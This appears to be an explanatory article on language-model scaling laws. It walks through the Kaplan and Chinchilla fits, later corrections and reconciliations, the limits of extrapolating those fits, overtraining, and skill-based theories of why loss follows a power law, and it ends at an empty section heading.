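# Scaling laws for language models, and whether they hold when the data and the teaching signal are held fixed

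## What is a scaling law, and what does it hold fixed?

A scaling law is a measured relation between how well a language model predicts text and the size of the model, the amount of training text, and the computation used in training. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes a simple pattern in which prediction error falls predictably as each of these grows, along a curve called a power law. The word "law" somewhat overstates the relation, because researchers find the curve by training many models and fitting it to the results, so it depends on the conditions of those training runs.

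Epoch AI's *scaling laws literature review* dates the modern study of the subject to 2017, when Hestness and colleagues found power laws relating test error to the amount of training data in several domains. Two later studies established the approach for language models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, studied models of up to 1.5 billion parameters in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of up to about 16 billion parameters for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022).

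### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer that Kaplan and colleagues used had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word.

The model uses the tokens so far to estimate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. These probabilities depend on its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. A training algorithm compares the probabilities with the token that actually came next and changes the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. Repeating this over many billions of predictions produces a base model, which developers usually train further on examples or rewards before they release it.

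The score in this exercise is the cross-entropy loss. Chang, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, writes it as the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. For example, take the sentence "Dogs chase cats", with each word as one token. Suppose a model gives "Dogs" a probability of 1/8 as the first word, "chase" 1/4 after "Dogs", and "cats" 1/2 after "Dogs chase" (these probabilities are invented, and on the high side). The negative natural logarithms are 2.08, 1.39 and 0.69, and their average, 1.39, is the loss. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is 4 here. This means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens.

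A lower loss is better, and the loss rises sharply when the model gives a very low probability to the token that actually appears. Had the model given "cats" a probability of one in a thousand, that token alone would have contributed 6.91 and the average would have risen to 3.46. The loss doesn't measure whether the sentence is true or useful, and performance on a downstream task, such as answering exam questions, needs a separate test.

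No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect reader who has seen "Dogs chase" cannot be sure whether "cats" or "cars" comes next. The irreducible loss is the loss that a fitted law predicts for unlimited parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69 for their text and interpreted it as the entropy of natural text.

### Counting the compute

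In scaling-law papers, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). A standard approximation is C = 6ND.

The 6 comes from counting operations. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes about 2N operations. The backward pass, which calculates how the loss would change with each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4N. Training therefore needs about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

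Kaplan and colleagues, who gave this derivation, left out the part of the work that grows with the length of the context, the stretch of text that the model takes into account at once. For their models it was small. Hoffmann and colleagues later counted the operations in full for six models of between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals came to between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. (The two groups do not count N in quite the same way: Kaplan's excludes the embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens and positions into numbers, and Hoffmann's includes them.)

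DeepMind's Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The same compute could train a model twice as large on half as many tokens. The split that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal, and Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb for it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule only minimizes training loss for a given training budget. C leaves out inference compute, which is the compute used to run the finished model. This is why developers often train a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

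### What an exponent means

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a given factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Hoffmann and colleagues modelled the loss as the sum of the irreducible part, a term that shrinks as the number of parameters grows, and a term that shrinks as the amount of data grows. Their parameter term is 406.4 divided by N to the power 0.34, where N is the number of parameters and 0.34 is the scaling exponent.

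Each doubling of N multiplies this term by 2 to the power −0.34, or about 0.79, which cuts it by about 21 percent. The term adds about 0.35 to the loss at one billion parameters, 0.28 at two billion, 0.22 at four billion, and 0.17 at eight billion. The first of these doublings lowers the loss by 0.07 and the third by only 0.05, even though the third adds four times as many parameters. Halving the term takes nearly eight times as many parameters.

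A power law plots as a straight line on log-log axes, where equal distances represent multiplication by equal factors. For example, the logarithm of the parameter term is log 406.4 − 0.34 × log N, so plotting it against log N gives a line with slope −0.34. A larger exponent gives a steeper line.

On log-log axes, the curve for the total loss flattens as it nears the constant 1.69, and it is straight only after one subtracts that constant. Kaplan and colleagues fitted power laws to the total loss without a constant, which worked because their models were still far above any floor. Their exponent for parameters is 0.076, so doubling N multiplies the total loss by 0.95. This exponent describes the whole loss, while Hoffmann's 0.34 describes a single term of it, so the difference between them does not mean that the laws disagree by a factor of four.

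Better methods can lower a scaling law's line or change its slope. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* argues that algorithmic progress has so far only lowered the line: a year of progress may cut the compute needed for a given quality to a third, but the next improvement in quality still requires multiplying compute by as much as before.

### What a scaling experiment keeps constant

To measure the effect of model size, an experimenter has to hold other factors fixed. The two studies did this in much the same way.

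| What stays constant | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text mix | WebText2: web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma | MassiveText: 45% MassiveWeb, 30% books, 10% C4 (web text), 10% news, 4% GitHub code, 1% Wikipedia |
| Tokenizer | One, with 50,257 entries | One, kept even for side experiments on other text |
| Objective | Next-token cross-entropy | Next-token cross-entropy |
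| Architecture family | Transformers (the standard design for language models) | Transformers |
| Optimizer recipe | Mostly the Adam algorithm, with one standard learning-rate schedule | A tenfold fall in the learning rate, over a schedule matched to each run's length |
| Test text | 660 million held-out tokens of WebText2 | Fresh text from the training mix: smoothed training loss stands in for test loss |

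The mix of test text deserves the most attention. Some text is easier to predict, so a falling loss is evidence of a better model only if the test text stays the same. On the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, Chinchilla's loss was 0.337 bits per byte on GitHub code and 0.667 on general web pages. Bits per byte measures loss per unit of raw text, which reduces the effect of the tokenizer. On a test set of half code and half web pages, by bytes, Chinchilla would average about 0.50. If the test set were three-quarters code, the same model would average 0.42.

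The choice of tokenizer can also change the loss. Longer tokens are each harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even when the model predicts the underlying text just as well. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the constants in their laws depend on the vocabulary and tokenization and have no fundamental meaning.

Training recipes matter too. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed scaling studies and found that the equation, training setup and fitting method vary between them, and that each may change the resulting law. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, an older DeepMind model with four times the parameters and about the same training compute, but it also had a slightly different text mix, a modified tokenizer and a newer optimizer, AdamW. In a check on a 680-million-parameter model, the newer optimizer setup clearly beat Gopher's, so some of Chinchilla's margin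 probably comes from the optimizer. The 400-odd runs used to fit the Chinchilla law are better-controlled evidence than this comparison.

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models only on WebText2, but also measured the models' loss on books and Wikipedia. That loss fell in parallel with the loss on WebText2, with a roughly constant gap between them. The result shows how training on WebText2 carries over to other text, but doesn't measure the effect of a different training mix.

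### Three things that "fixed" can mean

Arguments about scaling often turn on whether something was "fixed", and the word covers three different conditions.

Under a *fixed distribution*, the amount of text may grow but its mix does not change. For example, a developer might go from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens while keeping the text half news and half code. Hoffmann and colleagues' main runs drew between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens from one mix and never completed an epoch, a full pass over the corpus. Weng calls this the data-infinite region.

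A *fixed corpus* is a stricter condition, in which no more text is available. A developer who has 10 billion tokens of Icelandic and cannot get more can only enlarge the model, repeat the text or change the method. Kaplan and colleagues created this condition on a small scale by training models on subsets of WebText2. On a small subset, larger models eventually stopped improving and began to overfit, learning peculiarities of the training text that did not help on new text.

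The distinction also affects what D means. In C = 6ND, D counts every token processed, including repeats, whereas in Kaplan's law for data it is the size of the dataset. Kaplan's default run processed about 131 billion tokens, or between five and six passes over WebText2. The two counts are the same when there is enough text to train without repeating any, but with a fixed corpus, the number of tokens processed, and therefore compute, can keep growing after the new text runs out.

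A *fixed teaching signal* means that the same kind of target determines how the model is updated. In ordinary pre-training on "Dogs chase cats", the target after "Dogs chase" is "cats", and every other token counts as wrong. In distillation, a second model acts as teacher and supplies probabilities instead, perhaps 50 percent for "cats" and 20 percent for "cars", so the same sentence has a more informative target. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards departs further from ordinary pre-training, because the model writes its own attempt at a problem, such as a sum, and an automatic check of the answer supplies the reward.

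The data distribution and the teaching signal can change separately. Adding a million pages of mathematical proofs to the corpus changes the distribution, but the signal is still next-token prediction. Distillation on an unchanged corpus changes only the signal. Training on rewards usually changes both, because the model's own attempts are new text that was not in any corpus. The experiments behind the standard scaling laws held both fixed but let the corpus grow.

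### Why forecasters care

A forecaster with a fitted scaling law and a guess at next year's compute budget can estimate the next model's loss before anyone trains it. In 2019, according to Epoch AI, Hestness and colleagues used their earlier result to make a similar forecast, predicting how much larger models and datasets would have to become to reach important performance milestones. Strictly, such an estimate applies only to a model trained on the same mix of text and the same targets as the models used to fit the law, and AI companies change both.

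How much this matters depends on where recent progress came from. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on how much data AI models need, argues that it came mainly from more and better data, including huge numbers of examples that companies commission from human experts, and from the compute used to produce that data. The essay's evidence is indirect. It points out that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and reasons that data must be the main driver because rivals can copy data, but not training tricks, through a public interface.

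If that is right, a forecast needs an estimate of how fast companies can produce new expert examples and automatically checked tasks, which a law fitted to web text doesn't provide. If most of the progress came instead from lower loss on much the same kind of text, projected compute alone is a decent guide. Forecasters often use effective compute, which multiplies training compute by an estimate of the gain from better methods and data. Because this combines both sources of progress in one figure, a smooth rise in it is compatible with either account.

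## How does loss fall with parameters, data and compute?

Predicting loss from a compute budget requires an equation with numerical constants. Kaplan's group published one in 2020, and Hoffmann's group replaced it in 2022. The two equations implied conflicting ways to allocate compute, and other researchers didn't work out why until 2024. They also found that some of the constants in Hoffmann's equation were wrong, though it was still the better of the two.

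### Kaplan's laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of WebText2. A standard run lasted 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each. The shape of the models hardly mattered. With the number of parameters held fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. It is therefore reasonable to describe a model by its parameter count, N, alone.

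"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" fitted three separate laws, each for the case where one resource is scarce and the others are plentiful. It measured compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

| Scarce resource | Fitted law | Change in loss from ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | −16% |
| Data | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | −20% |
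| Compute, split in the best way | L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | −11% |

The laws held across six orders of magnitude in parameters and eight in compute, but only a little over two in data. Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain the laws, and said that without one it was hard to know when to trust them.

The compute law assumes that the developer divides the compute budget well between model size and data. In Kaplan's fits, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, which leaves an exponent of 0.27 for data. By these fits, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as many tokens. The paper concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." Kaplan reasoned that larger models learn more from each token, so it is efficient to train a very large model and stop early, at a loss about 10 percent above the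 one it would eventually reach.

Kaplan's formula, extrapolated to the compute that DeepMind later used for Chinchilla, gives an optimal size of about 800 billion parameters, more than ten times Chinchilla's size. Developers moved toward larger models, though not quite that large. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters but only 270 billion training tokens.

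Kaplan and colleagues also warned that following their advice would eventually bring their scaling laws into conflict. If data grows only as C to the power 0.27, the data law implies that loss can fall no faster than roughly C to the power −0.03. The compute law predicts that it falls as C to the power −0.05, so it eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and expected their laws to fail there or earlier. They described that point as many orders of magnitude away, but 10,000 petaflop/s-days is about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, less than one and a half times the compute used to train Chinchilla two years later.

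### Chinchilla's three estimates

Hoffmann and colleagues also asked which N and D give the lowest loss for a given C, and answered the question in three ways.

For its first estimate, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters. Each size was trained four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, the paper identified the run with the lowest loss. A power law fitted to these runs gave a best model size that grows as C to the power 0.50, where C is compute.

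In their second method, Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained models of many sizes at each, using fewer tokens for the larger models to stay within the budget. At each budget, loss falls and then rises as model size increases, because small models lack capacity and large ones are trained on too little text. They fitted a parabola to each curve to find the model size with the lowest loss, which grew with the compute budget C as C to the power 0.49.

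The third method is the source of the equation that most people mean by "the Chinchilla law". It fits a single formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss. The parameter term, A/N^α, is the penalty for having only N parameters, which would remain even after perfect training. The data term, B/D^β, is the penalty for having taken only a limited number of training steps on a limited sample of text. This fit implies an exponent of 0.46 for model size.

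By all three estimates, parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, both should roughly triple. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the second method on two other bodies of text and got exponents of 0.50 for C4 (web pages) and 0.53 for GitHub code, which suggests that the even split is not specific to DeepMind's corpus. Each experiment used one kind of text throughout, so these results don't show what happens when the mix changes partway.

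### Deriving the best split

With the equation in hand, the best split follows from a little calculus. Since C = 6ND, choosing N also fixes D, at C/(6N). Substituting this gives the loss at a fixed budget as a function of N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N rises, the parameter term shrinks and the data term grows. The loss is lowest where a small change in N makes no difference, which is where the derivative is zero. Setting it to zero and multiplying through by N gives a simple condition:

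α × (A/N^α) = β × (B/D^β)

In words, the budget is well spent when the two penalties, each weighted by its exponent, are equal. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, both powers of C are one half. If β is smaller than α, data has weaker returns than parameters, so the developer needs proportionally more data to keep the penalties in balance.

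The table below applies the published constants to DeepMind's two large models.

| | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 280 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 300 billion |
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Parameter term | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.251 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.99 |

Gopher's extra parameters lower its loss by 0.031 relative to Chinchilla's, but its shortage of text raises it by 0.088. The net gap of 0.057 means that Chinchilla gives the correct token about 6 percent more probability, on a geometric average. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent, although part of that margin may come from Chinchilla's better optimizer. A smaller test avoids this problem. Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10²¹ operations each and the same batch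 size and learning rate. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size that Kaplan's law recommended, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to their own recommendation. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

The table conflicts with the claim that Chinchilla is compute-optimal. Its weighted penalties would be equal at the optimum, but they are 0.34 × 0.083 = 0.028 for parameters and 0.28 × 0.163 = 0.046 for data, so by the published equation Chinchilla is still too big. The formulas above put the best use of its compute at about 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, which is over 90 tokens per parameter rather than 20. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their third method favoured smaller models than the other two, and attributed this to how the fit weighted the runs with little compute.

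### Repairing the constants

The real reason was more mundane. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, set out to replicate the third method. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered it from a published chart, reading each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. This gave them 245 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. They left out five runs with very few tokens per parameter and unusually high losses, and fitted the same equation to the other 240. They got

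L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. First, DeepMind's fit had β = 0.2849, but the paper rounded it to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. Second, the fitting program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the value it was minimizing so small that it stopped before reaching the best fit. Hoffmann's group confirmed this second mistake, which had also produced an implausibly narrow confidence interval, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent on model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval so narrow would take some 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

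The refit strengthens the practical advice. The replicators calculate that the original third fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter (the exact ratio depends on the budget and the rounding), while theirs implies about 20, in line with the other two methods. With the new constants, the optimal model at Chinchilla's compute has about 73 billion parameters and trains on 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to what DeepMind used.

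Correcting the fit changed the predicted losses more than it changed the advice. Chinchilla's predicted loss rises to 1.97 and Gopher's to 2.00, which halves the gap between them to 0.026. The irreducible loss rises from 1.69 to 1.82, and Chinchilla's distance from it falls from about 0.25 to 0.16. The change in the irreducible loss is four times its standard error of 0.03, so it calls for caution as an estimate of the entropy of human text or as a basis for calculating how much improvement is left. The irreducible loss is also an extrapolation, since all the runs in the fit had losses of about 2 or more.

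In the refit, the reducible part of the loss falls as C^-0.178, where C is compute, when a developer splits the compute budget well between parameters and data. Ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, and about 50 times removes half.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed Kaplan's result partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise the rate gradually at the start of a run (warmup) and lower it towards the end (decay), and the decay improves the final loss. Kaplan's schedule was meant for runs of about 131 billion tokens. If one stops such a run at 10 billion tokens, the rate is still high and the loss is worse than in a run planned for 10 billion. Kaplan's shorter runs therefore looked worse than they should have, and Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this contributed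 to Kaplan's conclusion in favour of larger models. *Agentic Large Language Models* still attributes Kaplan's bias to unfinished training runs.

It turns out to be mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected the method one step at a time. They used two collections of web text and more than 900 training runs, with 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table shows the exponent for model size after each correction. Kaplan's raw exponent was 0.88, and the better-known 0.73 came after an adjustment for batch size.

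| Recipe | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Count the compute of the output layer | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

Kaplan's count of compute left out the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. That layer accounts for about 10 percent of the compute in the larger models but about 90 percent in the smallest, so Kaplan's small runs used far more compute than the count showed.

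The warmup lasted 3,000 steps for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. For the small models, the most efficient run would have been about that long in total. They had to train for longer than that to finish the warmup, which made small compute budgets appear to need more data than they did. As budgets grew, the tokens needed barely increased, so nearly all the extra compute seemed best used for larger models. The large batches distorted the results in a similar way, because at half a million tokens per step, a small model gets only a few hundred steps before its budget runs out.

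Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, the fix that Hoffmann's group thought essential, moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the exponent in the last row reaches one half with a constant learning rate. Decay therefore has little effect on how best to divide the compute budget. DeepMind was still right to use it, because it lowers the loss considerably, and Porian and colleagues found that this benefit grows with compute.

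Pearce and Song (2024) published a second explanation the same month, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, that required hardly any model training. They started from the Chinchilla equation and asked what Kaplan's group would have measured if it were true. Kaplan's count leaves out the embeddings, which make up most of a very small model. By the formula that Pearce and Song fitted to DeepMind's models, a model with one million parameters by Kaplan's count has about 5.7 million in total, and one with a billion has about 1.05 billion. A thousandfold increase in Kaplan's count over that range is therefore only about a 180-fold increase in total parameters. When they redid the optimization using Kaplan's count and range of model sizes, they got an exponent of 0.74 with DeepMind's original constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. They also trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million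 parameters, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

The two papers agree that the accounting matters and the decay schedule doesn't, but they differ on how much the accounting explains. Pearce and Song show that counting alone can produce a number like Kaplan's adjusted 0.73. Porian's group also explains the raw 0.88, but only by including the effect of warmup. I would give their account more weight because they changed the training recipe and ran their experiments at about Kaplan's scale, with roughly a thousand times the compute Pearce and Song used. In both accounts, the distortions are worst in the smallest models and fade as models grow. They tilted the fitted line at its low-compute end, where the change is barely visible, but extrapolating that line by a few orders of magnitude leads to a recommendation of 800 billion parameters.

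### How far a fit can be trusted

Kaplan's fits were excellent on his own data, which is a reason to be careful with every later fit. Some extrapolations have still been accurate. Porian's group fitted its tuned law on budgets up to about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, then trained one model with three times the largest budget. Its loss, 2.943, matched the predicted trend. The same law, extended by a factor of about 23,000 to Chinchilla's compute, gives an optimal model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's. The loss curves from the untuned recipes extrapolated poorly.

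Hoffmann's first and second methods give exponents that differ by only 0.01, but their estimates of the training tokens needed diverge as models grow. The estimates are 20.2 and 20.0 billion tokens for a one-billion-parameter model, and 216 and 292 trillion for a ten-trillion-parameter model. Hoffmann and colleagues also found some curvature in their results at the highest compute budgets but left it out of their fits. Including it would make the best models smaller still.

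Fitting parabolas, as the second method does, introduces another error. A parabola is symmetric, but under the Chinchilla equation the valley is symmetric (on a logarithmic scale of size) only if α and β are equal. Otherwise the fitted low point lies slightly to one side of the true one. Czech, Xu and colleagues examined such biases in a 2026 paper. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), which cites that paper, treats the broader problem that several different models can describe the same data about equally well, which it calls the "Rashomon effect". In Besiroglu's refit, for example, the standard error of B is 1,293 on an estimate of 2,085. It is this large because a larger B with a larger β predicts almost the same losses within the range of the data, though the predictions diverge outside it.

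A fairer test of a scaling law is to hold out the runs that used the most compute, fit the law to the rest, and predict the held-out losses. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) did this with five published sets of language-model runs, holding out about a tenth of each. The Chinchilla equation's typical error was 2.3 percent on DeepMind's runs, 2.2 percent on Farseer, a large recent set made with a single recipe, and about 10 percent on Porian's runs with a Kaplan-style learning-rate schedule. For a loss near 2, an error of 2.3 percent is about 0.046, which is larger than the gap between Chinchilla and Gopher under the refitted constants. Errors in the same direction would cancel in a comparison, so the equation may still rank two such models correctly, but its prediction of either loss isn't reliable to the third significant figure.

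*Skaling* (2026) adds that a close fit is weak evidence of good extrapolation. When fitted to the full Farseer set, the Chinchilla equation accounts for 99.5 percent of the variation in loss, but its error is about three times larger when extrapolating far beyond the known points than when predicting between them. Fitting it to only an L-shaped subset of the runs increases the far error by another factor of four. The paper proposes an equation that ties the effects of N and D together, as Kaplan's did. When fitted to that subset, the new equation cuts the far error by a factor of about six, but when fitted to the full set, it has almost no advantage at long range. The choice of runs therefore seems to matter about as much as the choice of equation.

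Bryant and Liu also propose a replacement, which had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests. It has eight adjustable constants where Chinchilla's formula has five, and Bryant and Liu ran the tests themselves, so independent confirmation would be useful. Their criticisms of Chinchilla's formula are hard to dispute, however. The formula puts no upper limit on loss, so with DeepMind's constants and fewer than about a million tokens, it predicts a higher loss than a model would get by giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. It also cannot represent overfitting or the difference between fresh and repeated text.

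*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) deliberately perturbed DeepMind's analysis and concluded that its central recommendation holds. That is believable, since loss changes little near the best model size for each compute budget, and the recommendation depends more on the ratio of the two exponents than on either one. If the training recipe is well tuned and stays the same, a forecaster can reasonably use the law to choose a model's size well beyond the fitted range, and to predict its loss to within a few percent for perhaps a factor of ten in compute. Longer extrapolations of the loss depend heavily on the estimated floor. Every test above used the same training text for the fitted runs and the predicted runs. Bryant and Liu state that a fit applies to one architecture family, one training distribution and one recipe.

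### Training past the optimum

The compute-optimal split leaves out the compute needed to run the finished model. Kaplan and colleagues noted that a smaller model is useful when inference compute matters. They estimate that a model from 0.6 to 2.2 times the optimal size can reach the same loss with at most 20 percent more training compute.

Suppose a developer wants to match Chinchilla's loss with a model half the size, at 35 billion parameters. With Besiroglu's constants, the parameter term rises from 0.081 to 0.104, so the data term has to fall from 0.075 to 0.053. That takes about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter, which is five times the usual ratio. Training takes about 30 percent more compute, or 1.8 × 10²³ extra operations. But a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process each token in use, so the smaller model uses 70 billion fewer operations per token. After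 about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, this saving exceeds the extra training compute. The smaller model also needs less memory.

A model a quarter of Chinchilla's size, with 17.5 billion parameters, would need about 29 trillion tokens and five times Chinchilla's training compute to reach the same loss. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough, because the parameter term alone would exceed Chinchilla's entire reducible loss. The best model size therefore depends on how much use the developer expects. Porian and colleagues cite an analysis by Sardana and Frankle, who added expected inference cost to the Chinchilla calculation and found that it favours smaller models.

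Such models are usually called "overtrained", which is a little misleading because their loss is still falling when training stops. Training GPT-3 and Gopher on only one to two tokens per parameter was more wasteful.

As a result, forecasters can no longer predict a deployed model's loss from training compute alone. The 35-billion-parameter model in the example used 30 percent more compute than Chinchilla and is no better at predicting text. The full equation can handle this because it takes N and D separately, but few of the runs used to fit it had ratios of tokens to parameters anywhere near those of a heavily overtrained model. A later set of runs by Gadre and colleagues, one of those that Bryant and Liu refitted, goes up to about 640 tokens per parameter. On the runs in that set that used the most compute, the Chinchilla equation was typically off by 3.7 percent. So as long as there is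 fresh text to train on, loss keeps falling smoothly well past the optimal ratio, though the equation predicts it somewhat less accurately.

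## Why does loss follow a power law?

Researchers don't agree on what causes scaling laws, and we need some idea of the cause to judge whether a law will keep its shape when developers change the text or the targets. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) counted at least three distinct explanations and called the causes poorly understood. Theorists have since added several more.

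### Skills learned in order of frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that predicting text takes very many separate skills, which they call quanta, such as knowing a fact or continuing a sequence of numbers. They assume that a network either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most frequently needed skills first, and that how often each skill is needed follows a power law.

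The law for loss follows in a few steps. Rank the skills by frequency, and let the skill of rank k matter for a share of predictions proportional to k^−(a+1), where a is some positive number. Suppose that each prediction depends on one skill, and that having the skill lowers the loss on that prediction by a fixed amount. A network with the first n skills then has excess loss only on the predictions that need a later one, so its excess loss is proportional to

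(n+1)^−(a+1) + (n+2)^−(a+1) + (n+3)^−(a+1) + …

For large n this sum is close to the integral of k^−(a+1) from n to infinity, which equals n^−a/a. The excess loss therefore falls as n^−a.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and a is also the scaling exponent for parameters. For data, suppose the network learns a skill only after it has appeared some minimum number of times in the training text. In D tokens, the number of times the skill of rank k appears is roughly proportional to D × k^−(a+1), so the rarest skill that reaches the minimum has a rank proportional to D^(1/(a+1)). Substituting this for n gives an excess loss that falls as D^(−a/(a+1)). With a = 0.35, a network with ten times the parameters has room for ten times as many skills, but a network trained on ten times the text learns only about 5.5 times as many, because each further skill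 is rarer than the last.

The model predicts two exponents, and the one for data should always be smaller. The table compares this prediction with four fits. The last is from *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026), which trained two-layer transformers on educational web pages.

| Fit | Parameter exponent, a | Predicted data exponent, a/(1+a) | Fitted data exponent |
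|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues (no irreducible loss) | 0.076 | 0.07 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues' refit | 0.348 | 0.26 | 0.366 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues | 0.365 | 0.27 | 0.503 |

Michaud and colleagues noted that Hoffmann's exponents fit their prediction slightly better than the rival prediction that the two exponents are equal, but they judged the results across many studies too messy to settle the matter. A correction to Hoffmann's constants a year later removed this support. The refitted data exponent is about five standard errors above Michaud's prediction, and the two refitted exponents are nearly equal.

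This is evidence against the way the model gets from skills to data scaling, more than against the idea of skills. The model treats parameters and text as independent limits on how many skills a network can learn, but larger networks learn more from the same text, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge.

They tested the mechanism on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed the assumed law with a = 0.4. In each subtask, a small network had to work out whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on a single subtask stayed flat and then dropped abruptly, while the average over all 500 fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. For the number of training steps, the theory predicts an exponent of 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, but the measured exponent was about 0.45, because rarer subtasks took less extra time to learn than the theory assumes.

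Evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for the first six models in Pythia, a family of open models, which implies that skill frequencies should fall as rank to the power −1.083. To check this, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and worked out how training on each token would change the model's parameters. They grouped tokens that would produce similar changes, assuming that these relied on the same skill. Many groups made sense, and group sizes fell as rank to the power −1.24.

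Michaud and colleagues estimate that the uncertainty in that slope is at least 0.2. When they tried the method on the artificial task, where the true slope was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. A slope of −1.24, give or take 0.2, allows any value of a from 0.04 to 0.44, which includes every parameter exponent in the table. The expected slope is also doubtful, because Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the same six Pythia models with an irreducible loss and got an exponent nearly twice as large.

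Most individual tokens also became gradually easier to predict over several model sizes. The theory can explain this if most tokens draw on many skills at once, but Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth process with no separate skills may be a simpler explanation. If the skills are real, a smooth average loss could hide sudden gains on particular tasks.

### Ever finer approximation

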